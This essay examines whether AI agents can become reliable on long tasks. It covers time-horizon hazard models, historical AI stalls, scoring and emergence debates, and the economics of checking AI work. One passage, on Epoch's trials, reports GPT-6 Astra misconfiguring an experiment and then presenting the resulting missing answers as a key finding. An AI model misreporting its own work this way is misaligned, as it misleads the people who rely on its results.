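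If the hazard falls over time, an agent with a given 50% horizon does better on very long tasks but worse on short ones, because more of its failures come early. With k at 0.6, the agent with a 40-hour horizon would have a 99% horizon of only two minutes, and closing the gap would take 37 months. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives 99% horizons about a twentieth as long as METR's curve does, although the two fit the data about equally well. He concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

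The human figure shows that the extrapolation is unreliable. For a person with a 50% horizon of an hour and a half, a k of 0.37 implies a 99% horizon of about a twentieth of a second, but people can do longer tasks than that with 99% reliability. Either the curve has the wrong shape for very short tasks or many of the recorded human failures had little to do with difficulty. Both could also be true of the AI results.

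### What a mixture of tasks conceals

Zhao shows that the fitted curves could not have revealed a falling hazard. Each task in METR's data has only one length, and tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can look like a falling hazard even if the hazard is constant within every task.

Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 100 hours. The agent's average success rate is 75% on one-hour tasks, 47% on ten-hour tasks and 44% on twenty-hour tasks. The rate drops steeply at first and then slowly because the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks that take ten hours or more, so almost all its successes at those lengths come from easy tasks. This can make it look as if the agent almost stops making mistakes after ten hours, even though its error rate on each kind of task is constant.

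Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proves that if β is below 1, so that the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% one, the same curve is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Zhao also simulated tasks of mixed difficulty with a constant hazard and fitted a Weibull curve to the results. The fitted k was 0.53, close to the values that had persuaded Ord. The fact that every model had a k below 1 doesn't show that the hazard falls within each task, since every model faced a similar mixture of tasks.

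Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the missing information, because the difficulty is the same in every run. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind. If success at the two-hour task is less likely, the hazard rises with task length.

Zhao applied this comparison to METR's newer set of tasks. For the median model, two successes on a task were about as hard as one success on a task 1.6 times as long. This suggests that the hazard rises during a task, the opposite of Ord's revised view. But when Zhao used only the tasks on which METR had timed people, none of the ten strongest models showed a clear departure from a constant hazard.

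Even analyzing repeated runs requires assuming that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as easy as a separate one-hour task, which METR's data cannot confirm. If long tasks are harder from the start, agents will do worse on them even if they don't become more error-prone as they go.

### The same steps inside a longer task

Zhao tested that assumption in four experiments and specified the main analyses before collecting data. Each problem gave a model a starting number and two lists. At each step, the model had to multiply the current number by the next entry in the first list, add the next entry in the second, and report the result. Each 24-step problem was identical to the first 24 steps of a 48-step problem, so Zhao could compare the model's accuracy on the same steps at both lengths. Every experiment used 100 new problems, and the model attempted each problem eight times at each length.

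| Experiment | Model | Steps compared | Length of the longer task | Fall in the share of runs with those steps all correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Qwen3-8B | 24 | 48 | 15.5 points |
| Second | Qwen3-8B | 24 | 48 | 14.0 or 12.8 points, depending on the settings |
| Third | Qwen3-8B | 24 | 48 | 9.5 points |
| Fourth | gpt-oss-20b | 48 | 96 | 31.5 points |

In the first experiment, the model got the 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when those steps were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when 24 more steps followed.

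Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists in the prompt, which added just 144 tokens. When Zhao kept the lists long but asked for only the first 24 results, accuracy recovered very little. On gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the effect.

The chance of an error at each step also rose during runs. If it had stayed constant, a model with a 90% chance of getting through 24 steps would have at least an 81% chance of getting through 48. In the first experiment, the success rate over all 48 steps was about 50 percentage points lower than a constant error rate implies. So the early steps were harder in longer tasks, and errors also became more frequent later on, two effects that METR's data cannot tell apart.

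The experiments used small open models on artificial arithmetic, so leading agents may not behave this way on real work. But the results show that the assumption behind the hazard estimates can fail badly, even with a modest increase in length.

Zhao also found that the model's error rate returned to the level of a short task when it received steps 25 to 48 as a separate problem, starting from the correct 24th value. A firm might get the same benefit by dividing a long job into parts and checking the result of each before the next begins. This works best for work that is already easy to verify, since the firm would need a way to check those intermediate results.

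### A study of agents wearing down

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) reached a bleaker conclusion about long tasks. The study covered 10,664 runs by nine models on four kinds of artificial task. The first three were keeping account balances, following a variable through a series of changes, and editing a string of characters step by step. In the fourth, an agent had to follow a hidden chain, using a tool to inspect each link and find the next one. A program had the correct answer to every task.

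On the chain task, seven of the nine models succeeded every time with two links, but none succeeded more than a third of the time with 16. DeepSeek-V3's success rate fell from 100% at four links to 67% at eight and 27% at 16. Across all four kinds of task, a constant error rate per step fit the decline better than two alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

But some of the declines were much steeper than a constant error rate per link would produce. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded on 87% of the eight-link chains. At a constant error rate, it would have succeeded on about 76% of the sixteen-link chains, but it succeeded on only 13%. A forecaster who had tested the model only on short chains would have greatly overestimated its success on longer ones.

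Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last third, and interprets this as a rising hazard. The drop does not show that, because the hazard rate covers only runs that have not yet gone wrong, while these averages include runs that had already failed. Since the agents rarely recovered from an error, accuracy would fall in later steps even if the hazard were constant.

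The study's forecast for real work is also unusable. It projects 42% success over eight steps from an average accuracy of 61% per step and a constant error rate, but those figures give 0.61^8, or about 2%. The models in the study, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, are also old or small by late 2026 standards.

A more useful result is that when Mittal shortened the history that the models could see, as firms often do to save money, success fell faster as tasks grew longer. This does not contradict Zhao's finding that a longer prompt does harm, because Zhao gave the model more data to search through, while Mittal took away part of its record of what it had done. Hu and colleagues' agents had a similar problem when the evidence of their mistake was no longer visible to them.

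A full record has drawbacks too, because it preserves the model's errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that models make more mistakes when their earlier mistakes remain in their context, and that larger models have the same problem. Letting a model reason before each answer reduces the effect, which is one reason to doubt that results from older models that answer immediately will apply to the agents of late 2026.

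### Why nobody has measured a 99% horizon

Researchers could try to settle these disagreements by measuring how long a task can be before an agent's success rate falls below 99%. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher and lead author of its original study, estimates that this would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. METR's whole suite had fewer tasks than that in early 2026.

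The number is so large because an agent with a true success rate of 99% still has a 5% chance (0.99^300) of completing 300 independent tasks without a failure. A perfect score on 300 tasks is therefore decent evidence that the agent's true rate is above 99%. Thirty tasks would be too few, because an agent with a true rate of 90% would complete them all about 4% of the time.

Running an agent on 30 tasks ten times each is no substitute for testing it on more tasks. In METR's data, an agent usually gets the same result each time it repeats a task, so the extra runs reveal little about how it would do on new ones. If the tasks are too similar, they may all leave out a situation that would make the agent fail.

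The tasks also have to be nearly free of mistakes. If 2% of them have a wrong answer key or are impossible to complete, even a perfect agent will score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon will be zero. Test designers often fail to meet this standard, as they did with the airline tasks in τ-bench.

Timing one person on each of 300 half-hour tasks takes 150 hours, which METR could easily manage. Doing the same for 300 40-hour tasks takes 12,000 hours, nearly five times the total for all the timed attempts in its original study. Researchers should therefore be able to find out fairly soon whether the best agents' 99% horizon is closer to two minutes or to 35. Confirming that the horizon has reached a working week will be much harder, even if it does so on schedule.

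Firms with many similar cases can measure reliability more easily. A company that gets 10,000 refund requests a month can have staff check a random sample of several hundred and learn whether an agent handles 99% of requests correctly. The result applies only to that company's refunds, but the company doesn't need it to apply more widely. An accounting firm that does 20 large audits a year would need 15 years to collect 300 cases, and by then it would have replaced the agent many times.

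## What past stalls in AI progress predict

Tests of today's agents can't show whether the next generation will fail in the same ways, so forecasters also look at how earlier weaknesses ended. Computers played Go badly for decades, then improved enough within a few years to beat the world's best players. Optimists expect agents' unreliability to end the same way. If long stalls tend to end in sudden gains, years of slow progress are a poor reason to expect a weakness to last.

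A *stall* is a period in which a weakness improves little despite much effort to fix it. The table compares six goals that AI researchers once found very hard with one weakness that remains.

| Goal or weakness | Became a target | Length of stall | What ended it | Pace afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer Go | 1968 | About 6 years, from 2000 | A new search method, then neural networks | Master level in 6 years, superhuman in 11 |
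| Protein structure prediction | 1994, as a regular contest | About 10 years | Neural networks | Score on the hardest proteins doubled in 4 years |
| Winograd schemas | 2010 | About 8 years | Large language models | From guessing to 90% in under 2 years |
| ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | 2019 | About 4 years, for GPT models | Models that reason before answering | From 5% to 76% within a year |
| Speech recognition | 1950s | Roughly the 2000s | Neural networks | About 5 more years to match professionals on phone calls |
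| Driverless cars | 2004, as a public race | No single stall | No single advance | 16 years to a public service without drivers |
| Hallucination | January 2022 at the latest | Hard to date, as progress has been uneven | Nothing yet | Rarer, but not gone |

### The sudden cases up close

Go became famous as a game that computers couldn't master. From about 2000 to 2006, faster processors hardly improved Go programs, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. Chess programs used extra speed to look more moves ahead, but Go programs couldn't make good use of it. In 2006 programmers adopted a method that plays out many games from the current position and concentrates on the moves that have done best so far. More computing power then made programs stronger again, and *The grand challenge of computer Go* (Gelly, Kocsis and colleagues,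 2012) reported play at the level of human masters.

The second advance came from neural networks, which programmers began to try in late 2014. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes AlphaGo, which used some networks to judge positions and others to choose moves. AlphaGo beat the European champion 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016.

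Progress in Go looks sudden mainly when measured from 2014, and slow over a longer period. Programs reached beginner level before 1987 and superhuman play in 2017, more than 30 years later, according to Grace (2020) in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) estimates that the same progress in chess took about 49 years.

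Protein structure prediction is a clearer example. The task is to predict a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids, and a contest held every two years since 1994 has scored attempts out of 100. On the hardest proteins, the best teams' scores stayed near 40 for about a decade. DeepMind's AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and its successor scored 87 in 2020, close to the accuracy of laboratory measurements.

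A Winograd schema tests whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large," "it" means the trophy, but if "small" replaces "large," "it" means the suitcase. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) recounts that no program did much better than chance in a 2016 contest. Systems based on the language model BERT were still no better than guessing in 2018. In May 2019 a system scored 72.5%, and in November another scored 90.1%.

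Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom helped develop the challenge, don't believe that these programs acquired common sense. Douglas Hofstadter had warned one of them in 2011 that the challenge would inspire clever tricks for one narrow kind of sentence, and they now think he was right. AI got past the stall on the test without overcoming the weakness that the test was supposed to measure.

The stall on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, affected only one family of models, which makes it a weaker example than it first appears. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that GPT models went from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024, and that OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. But brute-force search had reached about 50% years earlier, and a combination of public competition programs that used little computing power could score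 81%. OpenAI had also trained o3 on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles, so some of the gain may have come from a developer finally preparing for the test.

AI scores rose much faster on the latest version, ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. Chollet (2026), which introduced it, reported that leading AI systems scored below 1% in March. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for those two models. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions and 99.9% when it could keep its private reasoning from one move to the next. In one of the runs in the 99% range, Astra used fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more moves than people even in games it solved. A few months of low scores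 is too short to count as a stall, but it shows that a score near zero can be a poor guide to how the next model will perform.

### New methods that worked slowly

A new method ended the stall in all four sudden cases. This supports one of the optimists' points, that years of failure with an old method may be a poor guide to how long a new one will take. ARC Prize argued that no amount of extra computing power would have got GPT-4 to o3's score and that further progress depended on new ideas.

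Speech recognition shows that a new method may fix a weakness only gradually. In 2011, after a decade of small gains, researchers used neural networks to cut errors on recorded phone calls by about a third. No system matched professional transcribers on such calls until 2016, and noisy rooms and unfamiliar accents remained hard after that. One plausible reason is that the errors had many causes, and the new method reduced the errors from each cause without eliminating them.

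No single breakthrough produced driverless cars. No vehicle finished the US military's desert race in 2004, and five finished the next year. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in 2020, but five years later such services covered only a handful of US cities.

Self-driving cars are probably a better guide than Go to the progress of AI agents that work unsupervised. A car that crashed on one trip in 100 would be too dangerous to use, even though a Go program that lost only one game in 100 would be a champion. Engineers built cars that could drive themselves under supervision long before they built any that could do it alone, and removing the need for supervision took most of the development time.

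### How steady progress can look sudden

Sometimes an AI improves steadily at a skill it is weak in, but its score jumps because it gets credit only when every step is right. If a task has 500 steps and any error is fatal, an agent with a 99% success rate per step completes the task 0.99^500 = 0.7% of the time. Raising the success rate per step to 99.9%, an improvement of less than one percentage point, raises the completion rate to 61%.

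Now suppose that developers halve the error rate every year:

| Year | Errors per step | Chance of completing all 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.004% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 8% |
| 4 | 0.25% | 29% |
| 5 | 0.125% | 54% |
| 6 | 0.0625% | 73% |

The errors fell at the same rate throughout, but someone who looked only at the last column would see a stall in the first two years and a breakthrough soon after. This could happen with long agent tasks, at least where agents can't repair their mistakes.

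The same arithmetic gives less support to optimism about very high success rates. Going from 0.7% to 61% took a tenfold cut in errors, but going from 61% to 99% takes a further fiftyfold cut, to about one error in 50,000 steps. Crossing a threshold like this can make an agent useful very quickly, but it won't make the agent reliable enough to work unsupervised.

### The dispute over scoring

Researchers have argued since 2022 about how many of AI's apparent jumps come from thresholds like this. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an *emergent ability* as one that larger models have and smaller ones lack, so nobody can predict it by extrapolating from smaller models.

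Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring usually creates the jump. If an answer counts only when every token is right, a smooth rise in accuracy per token produces a sharp rise in the score, as in the 500-step example. They found that more than 92% of the claimed jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring methods. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives full credit if the model ranks the right option first and none otherwise.

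Schaeffer and colleagues also tested GPT-3 and its relatives on adding four-digit numbers. Exact-match scores seemed to jump with model size. When the researchers instead counted the wrong characters in each answer, the same answers improved smoothly with size. Using more test questions, they also found that the small models, which had seemed unable to add at all, were sometimes right.

Several replies found abrupt changes that remain under a different scoring method. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared their test scores with their *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On MMLU, a four-option exam, every model stayed at about 25%, the rate for guessing, until its loss fell to roughly 2.2. The probability that models assigned to the right option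 showed the same threshold. As loss fell further, scores climbed gradually, so the threshold marked the start of progress rather than a leap to mastery.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. In its experiments, training runs that differed only in their random starting conditions fell into clusters, with some models learning a skill and others not. Larger models were more likely to learn it. The average over many runs can therefore rise smoothly with model size even though each run either learns the skill or doesn't. A company that trains one giant model will see a jump. Training many giant models costs too much, so the evidence comes from toy models and from larger ones with some parts reset.

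In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), models switched abruptly between behaviors during training, even when the researchers scored them by probabilities. The models switched back and forth, and their performance on ten common tests stayed stable, so this is evidence of instability more than of sudden progress. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that smoother scoring removes some jumps and leaves others. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview from October, still describes their suddenness as contested.

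Employers may not care who is right. A client pays for a finished report, not for each correct token, so a jump that is an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring still affects the labor market. The dispute matters to forecasters because it affects how much warning they will get. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right about most jumps, forecasters who track errors per step can see a jump coming while the score for whole tasks is still near zero. But if luck partly determines whether a model learns a skill, its developer may find out whether it did only after training it.

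### Whether work tasks fall in waves

AI's test scores can jump without a jump in the share of work it can do. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) looked for jumps in that share using 6,648 at least partly text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. The MIT team had 41 models write answers and collected over 60,000 ratings from people with experience of the work. An answer succeeded if the rater thought a manager would accept it without edits.

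The team calls it a *crashing wave* when AI goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on a narrow band of tasks. This happens if success falls steeply as tasks get longer, because each improvement raises success on tasks just beyond the previous limit. In a *rising tide*, success falls slowly as tasks get longer, and each improvement raises it a little on tasks of all lengths.

The team found that AI progress was like a rising tide, with newer models improving by a similar amount on short and long tasks. When a task took people ten times as long, the models' success rate fell from 60% to about 53%. It would have fallen to about 34% with the steeper slope the team calculated from METR's data. On tasks of about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% in spring 2024 to just over 70% by autumn 2025.

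If that pace continues, AI will succeed on most of these tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030, and by 2035 it could do them as well as an average worker almost every time. Mertens and colleagues consider this a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow, but even this would be a fairly long wait for anyone who needs an agent to be right every time.

The study provides less evidence about long tasks than its range of task lengths suggests. Some tasks take people more than a week, but each prompt contained all the information the model needed, and answers were limited to 700 words. The models didn't have to open files, consult colleagues, or carry out a hundred-step process in which an early mistake could ruin the rest. The team points out that METR's tasks differ in kind, and that this may explain METR's steeper slope.

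Its data also stop in late 2025. In the following year, the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3%, which looks much more like a wave. Both results can be right, because AI may improve evenly at short pieces of writing and advice, and abruptly at large projects that a client accepts or rejects as a whole.

### Jumps in other technologies

The history of other technologies provides a larger sample. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, of about 38 technological trends. The researchers looked for single events that brought more progress than the earlier trend would have brought in a hundred years. They found ten clear cases. About a third of the trends had at least one, and these jumps accounted for about 14% of all the progress.

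Some sudden jumps in technology came from a new method. A thousand years of work on explosives had raised their power only from about 0.5 to 2 times that of the same weight of TNT, and the first nuclear weapons raised it to about 4,500 times. Other jumps came when a technology crossed a threshold. Planes got faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly that far. When one crossed without stopping in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Grace thinks people who followed the speed of rockets could have predicted a similar jump when missiles became able to cross the ocean.

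Jumps often marked the start of faster growth. In 14 of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, at least one of those changes coincided with a jump. Forecasters who see a persistent weakness suddenly shrink should therefore expect it to keep shrinking quickly for a while.

The survey gives less reason to expect jumps in AI itself. Neither of its two AI trends, chess and image recognition, had a substantial jump. Jumps were also more common in secondary features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in how well it did its main job. Grace asks whether jumps are rarer where people work harder on a problem but leaves the question open. If they are, progress on a weakness that every AI company is trying to fix is less likely to jump.

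### Stalls that nobody remembers

AI Impacts studied trends that people had suggested because they suspected a jump, so its figure of a third is an upper limit on how common jumps are in technology generally. *A prior for technological discontinuities* counted 12 big jumps among 50 technologies. Its author guesses that a closer look would confirm four of them, or 8% of the technologies, and suspects that even this is too high.

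Lists of broken stalls in AI overstate how often stalls end suddenly. In a hypothetical set of 100 stalls, 20 end suddenly, 30 end gradually over many years and 50 are still going. People retell all 20 sudden endings because they make good stories, but they remember perhaps five of the gradual ones and rarely think of the other 50 as stalls. A writer who collects the familiar cases will find that 80% ended suddenly, although only 20% of all the stalls did.

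The table at the start of this section has this problem too. It includes Go and protein structure because their outcomes are well known. Four of its six cases ended suddenly, which shows that a long stall can end that way but not how often it happens. The examples on the other side are also selective, because a list of remaining weaknesses leaves out the ones developers have fixed.

A fair count of how many weaknesses disappear needs a list drawn up before the outcomes were known. The list of 50 quirks in the Stanford study comes close, because the quirks came from earlier papers. Nearly half had practically vanished, but most of the 50 had never received years of dedicated work. Weaknesses that have persisted despite such work should disappear less often. AISI's list of eight limitations could be a better test if someone checks it again in a few years.

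### What the age of a stall predicts

Without a reliable count, a forecaster can fall back on the age of the stall. J. Richard Gott, an astrophysicist at Princeton, proposed a rule for this in 1993. He assumed that an observer encounters a thing at a random moment in its lifetime, so the fraction of its life that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A stall that is T years old lasts at least t more years if that fraction is no greater than T/(T + t). Therefore

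P(at least t more years) = T/(T + t).

Gott's favorite example was the Berlin Wall, which was eight years old when he visited it in 1969. Under the rule, it had an even chance of standing for at least another eight years and a 29% chance of standing for at least another 20, and it fell 20 years after his visit.

For a stall that has lasted four years, the rule gives a 67% chance of at least two more years. But that calculation measures the stall in years, and weaknesses disappear because people work on them. If we measure it in cumulative effort instead, and that total grows tenfold a year, the rule gives the stall a 1/10 chance of lasting another year.

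| Further time | Clock in years, stall of 4 years | Total effort doubles yearly | Total effort grows tenfold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| 2 years | 67% | 25% | 1% |
| 4 years | 50% | 6% | 0.01% |

These figures illustrate how much the forecast depends on whether time is measured in years or in effort. The rule ignores everything a forecaster knows about a weakness except its age. If time is measured in effort and effort grows steadily, even age makes no difference, because a one-year stall and a ten-year stall are equally likely to last another year.

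People who expect AI's weaknesses to last usually measure past stalls in years, while those who expect the weaknesses to be overcome measure them in effort. *AI's Reliability Gap* uses both measures. It measures the past by a 10,000-fold growth in effective compute, but doubts that this growth can continue. If next year's effort only equals last year's, the chance that a weakness survives the year rises from 10% to about 53%. The view that people can manage the weaknesses doesn't depend on either measure, because it holds even if the weaknesses last, provided firms build checks around them quickly enough.

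The record so far counts heavily against the fastest clock, which measures time by effort and assumes that effort grows tenfold a year. When ChatGPT launched in November 2022, hallucination had been a declared target for about ten months. Measured in calendar time, the rule gave it a 17% chance of lasting another four years. On the fastest clock, the chance was one in 10,000, yet hallucination is still here. This can't be explained by choosing the example in hindsight, because even among 1,000 such weaknesses, we would expect none to last that long under the rule. The Stanford quirks that vanished took about 16 months on average, but on the fastest clock half of all quirks should have vanished within four months.

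The most likely explanation is that work on any one weakness has grown more slowly than AI as a whole. It is unclear even when work on the consistency of agents began. If serious work began in June 2024, when Yao and colleagues published their test of consistency, the rule applied in years gives a 71% chance that the stall lasts another year. If the Princeton team is right that developers had hardly begun to train for consistency, and serious work has gone on for only six months, the chance is 33%.

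## When one unreliable step holds back a whole job

If agents stay inconsistent for years, this will affect some jobs much more than others. A shop that gets a clumsy product description from an agent can rewrite it in a minute, but an airline that gets a wrong maintenance record may have to ground a plane. Whether a persistent weakness becomes a bottleneck depends largely on how the steps of a job depend on each other and how hard it is to catch a mistake.

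### When quality multiplies

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch because a rubber seal called an O-ring had failed. The economist Michael Kremer named a model of production after the seal in 1993. In his model, each of a product's n steps has a quality between 0 and 1, and the value of the product is proportional to

q1 × q2 × … × qn.

Ten steps at 95% quality each leave the product with about 60% of its full value (0.95^10). Nine perfect steps and one at 60% quality give the same result, because excellent work at one step can't make up for poor work at another.

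Many jobs consist of separate tasks, so an error in one doesn't spoil the others. A clerk who handles ten refund requests, each with a 95% chance of being right, loses 5% of the value on average. An auditor who is equally reliable on each of ten steps loses 40% on average, because all ten must be right for the final opinion to be right. The same agent could therefore be good enough for the refunds but not for the audit.

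The model also implies that making one step more reliable helps more when the other steps already go well. Raising one step from 95% to 100% adds 5 percentage points to the job's success rate if the other nine steps are perfect, but only about 3 if they are all at 95%. The firms with the most careful staff would therefore lose the most by using an unreliable agent. Like LeCun's formula, though, the model underestimates the success rate where later steps repair earlier errors.

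### What partial automation does to the other steps

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies Kremer's model to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the rest and does them better.

An unreliable machine can improve a job even if it does its task worse than the worker did. As a toy example, suppose a job has two tasks, the quality of each equals the share of the day the worker spends on it, and the quality of the job is the product of the two. Splitting the day evenly gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a machine does one task at a quality of only 0.4, the worker can spend the whole day on the other, raising the job's quality to 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

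Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may have to automate several tasks together or none at all, even if machines improve smoothly. Suppose a product is worth $100 at full quality, people do each of its two tasks at 50%, and a machine for either task costs $25. This example ignores the time that machines free up. Without machines, the product is worth $25. One machine, even a perfect one, raises the value to $50 but costs $25, so the firm gains nothing. Two machines at 90% raise the value to $81 and cost $50, which leaves $31, or $6 more than the firm makes without machines. The firm should buy no machines until their quality reaches about 87%, and then buy both. This alone could cause a sudden change in hiring even if AI progresses steadily.

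Workers can earn more under partial automation, because the tasks they keep become more valuable as machines do the others better. The usual indices of how exposed jobs are to AI add up the risk to each task, and Gans and Goldfarb conclude that this overstates job losses where tasks depend on one another. Workers are protected only while a person is still better at some task, so the protection is strongest if AI's weaknesses persist.

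### The ceiling on speed-up

The Stanford economist Charles Jones has applied similar reasoning to whole economies. He calls the steps that hold down output *weak links*. A factory with excellent machines but an unreliable electricity supply produces little, and better machines hardly help. In his models, plenty of one input can only partly make up for a shortage of another.

A simple version applies to a single job. If AI does a share a of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, the job takes 1 − a of its old time. Output per worker can therefore rise by a factor of at most

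1/(1 − a).

Automating 90% of the work gives at most a tenfold speed-up. If AI does a fraction *a* of the work *s* times as fast as a person, and the person has to wait for it, the speed-up is 1/((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*).

| Share of work automated | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Most that any AI could give |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 75% | 3.1 | 4 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

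The share refers to working time, not the number of tasks. If an agent can do nine of a lawyer's ten tasks but the tenth takes half the day, the lawyer's output will only double.

An unreliable step that still needs a person limits how much each worker can produce, but it doesn't guarantee anyone a job. If AI automates 90% of the work, one worker can do what ten did before. All ten stay employed if customers want ten times as much at the new price, but nine lose their jobs if customers want no more than before. So a weakness in AI could hold back output for years even as many people lose their jobs.

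### When checking pays

Often the remaining human step is checking the AI's work. Suppose a person needs H minutes to do a task and v minutes to check an AI's attempt, the AI succeeds with probability p, and the person redoes every failure from scratch. With AI, the average time per task is v + (1 − p)H. This is less than H only if

p > v/H.

If a task takes a person an hour and checking the AI's work takes 15 minutes, using the AI saves time if it succeeds more than 25% of the time. If the check takes 50 minutes, the AI has to succeed more than 83% of the time.

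| AI's success rate | Average time with a 15-minute check | Average time with a 50-minute check |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60 minutes | 95 minutes |
| 50% | 45 minutes | 80 minutes |
| 83% | 25 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 99% | 16 minutes | 51 minutes |

If checking the work takes 50 minutes, even a perfect AI would save only 10 minutes. Once success rates are high, a firm gains more from faster checks than from a better model. Where an automatic checker exists, it brings the checking time, v, close to zero.

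An agent can be worth trying on a long task even if it usually fails. If an expert needs 16 hours to do a task and one hour to check an attempt, the agent only has to succeed more than about 6% of the time. Part of a failed attempt is often usable too, which lowers the required success rate. If the person can repair a failed attempt in 20 minutes instead of redoing the task, the required rate in the example with the 50-minute check falls from 83% to 50%.

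But checking may take longer as models improve. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a test in which weaker models made errors anyone would notice, such as missing relevant files or producing unusable results. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that a reader could find only by comparing several sources. Suppose a new model raises the success rate on a one-hour task from 70% to 85%, but its subtler errors raise the checking time from 30 minutes to 45. If a person redoes each failed task, the average time rises from 48 minutes to 54.

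Even in programming, a quick check can miss some failures. *AI's Reliability Gap* cites a test on 200 programming tasks in which the best system, running Claude Fable 5, wrote working code 72.6% of the time but secure code only 29% of the time. A programmer who checks only whether the program runs would accept a lot of insecure code.

### Trials on real work

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, has repeatedly tried to get AI models to do its own work. Its *How close is AI to taking my job* describes an early trial in which an agent moved part of an article from Google Docs to the publishing site Substack but handled the footnotes badly, so someone still had to finish the job.

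In a larger trial later, in October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, data center research and experiment design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. It got one attempt at each task, with no human help.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best. On average, their work met 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee's work. But Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

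One of GPT-6 Astra's failures fits Kremer's model well. While running a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models. The finding would have been wrong even if every step after the bad setting had been flawless.

The six models that Hong tested in November fell short too, even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. A high average across benchmarks doesn't guarantee acceptable work. Still, this evidence comes from one small research organization, and research may demand more judgment than most office work.

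*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), from the University of California, Berkeley, covers far more occupations. The researchers worked with more than 250 experts to build 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, mostly from projects the experts had already completed. An agent has up to five hours to complete a task on a virtual computer with the software a professional would use. Programs then compare the result with the expert's, and only a minority of tasks need a language model as a judge.

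The team published results for about 150 of the tasks. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, earned full credit on 24.0% of them. It had scored 82% on a well-known test of command-line work.

| Group of tasks | Codex's average score | Tasks with full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 65% | 38% |
| One or more from every field | 36% | 23% |
| Hardest | 11% | 0% |

Agents often got much of a task right without producing something a client could use. Some of this gap comes from the scoring, because many tasks have a condition the agent must meet to get any credit. In manufacturing, for example, the agent gets no credit if a cutting tool would collide with anything, however accurate the finished part would be. A workshop would apply the same strict rule.

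The result for the hardest group is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team chose that group's tasks for having defeated most agents. The models tested are also at least a generation old, and newer ones have improved greatly on the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports a test of simulated nine-hour workdays in which Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days, Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4%, and 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. The best agents of late 2026 would therefore probably complete more than one task in four.

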